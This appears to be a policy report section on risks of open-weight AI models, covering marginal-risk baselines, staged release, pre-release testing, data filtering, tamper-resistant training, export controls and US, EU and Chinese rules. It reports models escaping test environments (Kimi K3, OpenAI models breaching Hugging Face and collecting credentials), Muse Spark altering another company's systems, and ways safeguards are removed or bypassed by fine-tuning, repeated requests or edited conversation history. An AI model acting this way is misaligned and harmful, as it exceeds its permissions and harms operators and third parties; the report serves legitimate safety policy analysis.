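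### Fixed baselines, running totals and absolute limits

A fixed baseline would stop small increases from going unnoticed. If developers in the earlier example measured every release against the original level of risk, the second release would fail because it would bring the total risk to 10.25% above that level.

However, every later release would fail too, including models weaker than those already public. A developer measuring against 2023 technology might have to withhold a model much less capable than GLM-5.3, even though anyone could download GLM-5.3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the six companies in the table, said in a June 2025 report that a fixed standard could also handicap careful developers if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also recognises the opposite danger, which it calls "risk creep".

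A fixed baseline is more useful for measurement. According to the Forum, Anthropic compared models with a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed their risk, but could take other developers into account when choosing safeguards. Government testers could report how much a new model adds compared with both the last open-weight model and one from two years earlier. A hospital or software company would then see the total increase, even if the most recent increase was small.

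Someone could also keep a running total and limit how fast it grows. *Marginal Risk is BS* mentions a permitted rate but reports no known proposal for one. With a limit of 10% a year, only one of the 5% releases would fit into each year, because two would raise the total by 10.25%. This would slow the rise but not stop it, since 10% a year compounds to 61% over five years. The limit would also reward whoever published first, unless developers agreed on how to share the allowance.

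Someone has to keep the running total of risk, but no body has authority over developers in both the United States and China. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* more modestly recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what affects risk and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable.

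An absolute limit is the strongest of the three remedies. A developer decides in advance that it will not publish weights above a certain level of capability, whatever others have done. A small improvement over existing models then can't justify a release above the limit, and defenders can see models approaching it as scores rise. The limit is hard to set because tests predict real harm in biology poorly.

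Exceptions can also turn an absolute limit back into a relative one. Under Meta's definition, a model is critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without that model. Once one public model makes the catastrophe possible, an equivalent model can hardly meet that definition, so the rule can apply only to the first model.

The release of the first open-weight model to cross a capability threshold ends the lag, so a limit will work only if it binds the developer about to publish that model. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai, which have published the most capable open-weight models of 2026, were not among them.

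## What can be done if open-weight releases leave no warning

A company could publish the weights of a new model that matches the best closed models. This nearly happened on one index in October 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro with a higher score than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, though it didn't release the weights until November. With no lag, defenders could no longer use closed models to see what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Programmes like Project Glasswing would also lose most of their value, because attackers could download a model as good as the one the defenders have.

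Several measures don't depend on a lag. The open-weight developer can check its model for dangerous skills itself, then delay the release or leave those skills out. Governments can try to slow open-weight developers down so that a lag returns. Defenders can also prepare without waiting for evidence about a particular model.

| Measure | Who must act | Main cost | Value if the lag is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
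| Delayed or staged publication | Open-weight developer | Lost sales, slower outside research | Replaces the lag with a planned delay |
| Testing before publication | Developer and outside testers | Weeks of work per release | High, if a bad result can stop the release |
| Filtering training data | Developer, before training | Lost knowledge of legitimate science | Moderate for biology, low for hacking |
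| Tamper-resistant training | Developer | Extra training and research | Low so far |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Governments, closed developers | Lost exports, less flexible products | Can only affect later models |
| Bans | Governments, hosting companies | Loss of useful models | Low once copies have spread |
| General defences and faster patching | Software makers, infrastructure operators, health agencies | Money, staff, some faulty updates | High, if already in place |
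| Open models for defenders | Each organisation | Hardware and skilled staff | Moderate, since attackers have them too |

### Delaying publication

Özcan and colleagues want developers to take what they call a tiered approach, opening a model only as far as tests show is safe. For example, a developer could first offer a model as a hosted service, then give the weights to selected partners, and publish them only if no serious problem had come up. The developer can stop at any point before publication.

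Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, but it held back the weights for only two weeks, and a typical fix takes about 59 days to write and get widely installed. If a developer waited 59 days, the frontier would rise by about 2.3 ECI points, at 14 points a year, so a model that was level with the frontier when finished would be only slightly behind when the weights came out. The delay could do more harm commercially, because a rival might publish first. The developer would also have to serve all its customers from its own computers in the meantime, which is hard for a company as short of chips as Moonshot.

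Delaying a release fails if the weights leak or another developer publishes an equivalent model. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Someone also has to decide which tests a model must pass before each stage. Özcan and colleagues consider formal international standards too slow, so they want government AI safety institutes to set the first thresholds and test methods. They suggest building on AISI's work on safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence and reasoning.

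### Testing before publication

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous skills before publishing it, and Moonshot let the British and American institutes test Kimi K3 before releasing its weights. The institutes published their results four days before the release. Neither institute could have stopped the release, and four days is too little time for defenders to repair much.

In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes making such tests compulsory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. They would cover hacking, biological and alignment risks. He would rely on the tests to determine whether open-weight models are more dangerous. He concedes that the system would have to be global, so China's government would need to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's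 interest too.

A common objection to testing an open-weight model's safeguards is that anyone can remove them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, for instance by fine-tuning. This is true, but the reply is weak because a closed developer can see the problem and withdraw access.

A better answer is to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did. Tests can also look for dangers that don't involve a malicious user. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A test that caught this behavior would also help people who leave the model's safeguards in place.

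Further training can bring out skills that a test misses, as it did with GLM-5.3, so testers should leave a margin below any danger threshold. This means holding back some models that would have been safe to release.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Refusal training stops a model from giving out harmful information it has learned, but an attacker can remove the refusals. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that information, so that removing the refusals gives the attacker little of use.

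O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text useful for biological weapons removed. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in some versions a classifier then checked the flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

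The filtered models had much less knowledge of topics related to biological threats than the ordinary ones, and did as well on unrelated tests. They still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats. Safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps of further training.

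This attack was large for a test of its kind, but it used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, which used about 550 billion. A state or a rival AI company could run a much longer attack if it could find enough suitable text. The models were also far smaller than the best open-weight models of 2026, which may work out more of the missing material from the ordinary science that a filter leaves in.

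O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous information that was filtered out of their training data when the prompt supplies it, as a search tool would. An attacker who connects a filtered model to the web or to a collection of scientific papers can therefore recover some of what the filter removed.

Other tests suggest that filtering helps but is far from sufficient. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, filtering reduced a model's advantage over guessing on harmful questions by about a third. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, yet a fine-tuned version of the model still performed about as well as o3 in SecureBio's tests. It is hard to say how much that filter achieved without an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison.

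The genome model Evo 2 gives a clearer example of a filter that attackers could partly undo. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the published model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people made it better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses that were not in its training data.

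Filtering is less promising for hacking, because a model that writes good software has to understand how software fails. GLM-5.3 also gained its exploit skills through practice in post-training, which a filter on the pretraining data would not have prevented. Even in biology, filtering makes a model less useful to some legitimate users. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses would need a different model, and the developer has to accept that loss before training begins.

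### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make a model's safeguards hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks made little progress. They reported that the protection survived hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning.

Tests can easily overstate how well an open-weight model's safeguards resist tampering. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that safeguards designed to resist tampering could fail after small changes to the attack, such as different fine-tuning settings. Once a developer releases a model's weights, attackers can try as many methods as they like, including ones invented years later.

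AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Ordinary refusals are weaker than these approaches. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused one of AISI's tasks but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. Amodei is hopeful about research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which aims to keep some kinds of knowledge in separable parts of a model.

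Companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters. The Next Web reports that the French developer Mistral has published one called Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. This is useful for a business that wants to control its chatbot's output, but an attacker running a private copy of a model would not install it.

### Limits on chips and distillation

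Limits on supply can't affect a model that already exists, but they might cause its developer to fall behind again by the next release. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade this limit. He wants the US government to enforce chip controls more strictly and to deter industrial-scale distillation. By the rough formula for catching up, losing distillation might add three to six months to the lag, though probably less in practice.

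Both kinds of limit can be evaded. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Anthropic introduced new technical barriers to distillation in October. One stops users from altering a conversation's history, which had helped some of them extract Claude's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It also stops honest customers from editing that history for their own products.

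Export controls can also cut off defenders' access to models. Khawam (2026) describes a case in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days later. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

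None of these limits would help if an American company with plenty of chips published the weights of its best model.

### The American debate over a ban

The US government repeatedly considered acting against Chinese AI developers in 2026. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American business with listed organisations. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

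Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table".

The industry mostly opposed restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 startups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

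Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei also opposes a ban. He points out that stopping American businesses from using a model does little to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Just Security adds that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

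MacCarthy agrees that banning all open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but he wants to ban those that fail a safety assessment. He expects the government could enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies. Some people would still get the banned models, but he compares the ban to gun control, which he says has improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

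The comparison is only partly convincing. A gun seller has to supply each buyer, but everyone can get a model from a single surviving copy. People copied WizardLM 2 elsewhere within hours, before Microsoft deleted it. MacCarthy's argument about cloud companies is stronger, because the largest models need hardware that few individuals own. But an attacker could rent that hardware in a country that American law doesn't reach, which is why MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China.

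By mid-October, the government had not put the open-weight developers on the Entity List, according to Zhou. Mozilla said Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

Some people would prefer to compete with Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. A bill that advanced in Congress would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Safer models could protect ordinary users who switch to them, but an attacker will choose whichever model is most useful for the attack.

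### American reviews that leave out open weights

In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for checking the hacking risks of advanced models before release. It reportedly exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering American companies' open-weight models, while MacCarthy thinks it also covers Chinese ones. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, because the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

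If the reports are right, a developer can avoid the review by publishing the weights. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the new model from testing.

Exempting open-weight models from the framework made some sense while they were well behind, because a review of closed frontier models would find new dangers first. If the lag is zero, the framework does not cover half of the models that could introduce a danger, including all those that nobody can withdraw after release.

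An agreement on safety audits has a similar limitation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. All six are American, and the agreement does not cover the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

Congress may go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If important open-weight models kept coming out every two and a half months, as in 2026, about seven more would be released in that time.

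A power to block releases would be valuable if an American developer was about to publish dangerous weights and the law covered them, but it would not stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights on a Chinese server.

### European and Chinese rules

The EU AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An open-weight model that matched the frontier would probably exceed this threshold, and its developer would have the same duties to assess and reduce serious risks as the developer of a closed model. A very efficient developer might stay below the threshold, though the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

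The Act's voluntary Code of Practice recognises that a model is hard to monitor once its weights are released. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages open-weight developers to focus on building in safeguards before release, providing clear documentation and telling later users about the risks. They warn that regulators could still examine closed models closely while giving similar open-weight models little oversight.

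Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could use this power to take a hosted service off the European market, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The duties the Act places on developers before release are therefore more useful against open weights than the Commission's powers afterwards.

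China's government has the most influence over the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with matters such as content control and intellectual property. Stanford's Graham Webster, quoted in The Next Web, says China's rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI.

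If open-weight models no longer lagged behind closed ones, a Chinese requirement to test models for hacking and biology capabilities before publication could help more than any American ban. MacCarthy hoped that talks with China due to start in September would begin this kind of cooperation. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if every model, foreign or domestic, had to pass a safety review to enter the American market. The exemption for open-weight models gives up that leverage.

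### Defences built without a specific warning

Some defences work against many kinds of attack, so organisations can build them before anyone identifies a dangerous model. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, tightened controls on its computing clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. None of these steps depends on knowing which model an attacker will use. The usual obstacle is that organisations put off such work until something goes wrong.

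Preparing in advance matters even more when attackers adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI notes that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. If a hospital needs three months to respond to each new open-weight model, and an important one arrives every two and a half months, the hospital will always be behind. It would do better to spend its money on protections that don't need changing for each model.

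Faster patching reduces the exposure that remains. If software makers could get fixes installed automatically within three days instead of 45, a typical fix would take 17 days from start to finish instead of 59. Governments or large companies might have to pay volunteer maintainers for their share of this work. Automatic updates sometimes break things, and they don't help with cameras or factory equipment that nobody can update. Owners may have to disconnect or isolate those devices.

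Preparation has to start earliest in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Protective equipment, vaccine factories and screening of DNA orders have to be in place before such a model exists, as Toner's proposals for the adaptation buffer also imply. Governments would therefore be paying for capacity that they might never use.

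### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Another response to a zero lag is to give defenders the same open-weight models that attackers have. The best-documented example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Language models that sort Hugging Face's security alerts helped the company notice the intrusion. It then wanted to use AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours what would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the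 stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An open-weight model behind the frontier was therefore good enough to investigate an attack by some of the most advanced models. Reading a record of an attack is easier than carrying one out, so defenders may not always need the best model.

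This is only one case, though, and GLM-5.2 helped mainly with the investigation after the break-in. Hugging Face also has specialist staff and powerful computers. One reader asked under the disclosure whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for organisations with less hardware, and it is still unclear whether it would. According to Mozilla, the best model that fitted on one graphics processor was 23 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis' index in September. In Mozilla's developer survey, 27% of respondents had trouble with infrastructure or computing costs and 23% with the complexity of running a model.

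Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone, "not just the biggest companies".

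A closed developer can meet part of this need by approving defenders for less restricted access, as Anthropic now does. But an organisation has to apply before it is attacked, and it still depends on the provider. If a US ban on Chinese models had been in force in July, Hugging Face would not have had the tool it used.

### Whether some capabilities should stay unpublished

Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 work on marginal risk, argues that restrictions on models and chips can gain a few months at most. He doubts that distillation explains why open-weight models stay so close to closed ones. American companies already hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic blocks Chinese customers, yet the gap has not grown. In his view, Chinese developers have made improvements of their own, and the main methods for training frontier models are not secret. Once one company shows that something is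 possible, others can concentrate on reproducing it.

Kapoor also points out that capabilities would keep spreading even if governments banned new open-weight models. People could build better scaffolding around the models they had already downloaded, including software specialised for cyberattacks. He concludes that governments should use any time gained through restrictions to give defenders broad access to AI and make society harder to attack.

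GLM-5.3 fits Kapoor's estimate, since it took under five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. His point about distillation is less certain, because the gap might have been even smaller without the barriers, and nobody can check. A few months can also be valuable. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox during the lag after Mythos Preview, which is the kind of use Kapoor recommends.

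Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Amodei does not want a blanket ban, but he also disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Z.ai has made its case for openness mostly by releasing GLM-5.3's weights to everyone soon after its security partners had started using the model. The reasoning seems to be that open weights let a small software company in any country search its own code without an American developer's permission. Z.ai has said less about the risks. The Next Web reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from TechCrunch.

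The case for openness is stronger for hacking than for biology. A model that finds a software flaw can help the software's owner repair it, and one repair can protect every user. Explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous gives hospitals no comparable way to protect their patients. A delay of a few months is also worth much less if a defence takes years to build, which strengthens the case for never publishing the capability.

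But that policy works only if almost every capable developer follows it. Suppose ten developers could publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding not to. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. As training gets cheaper, more developers will face the decision, and the chance that all of them hold back will fall further.
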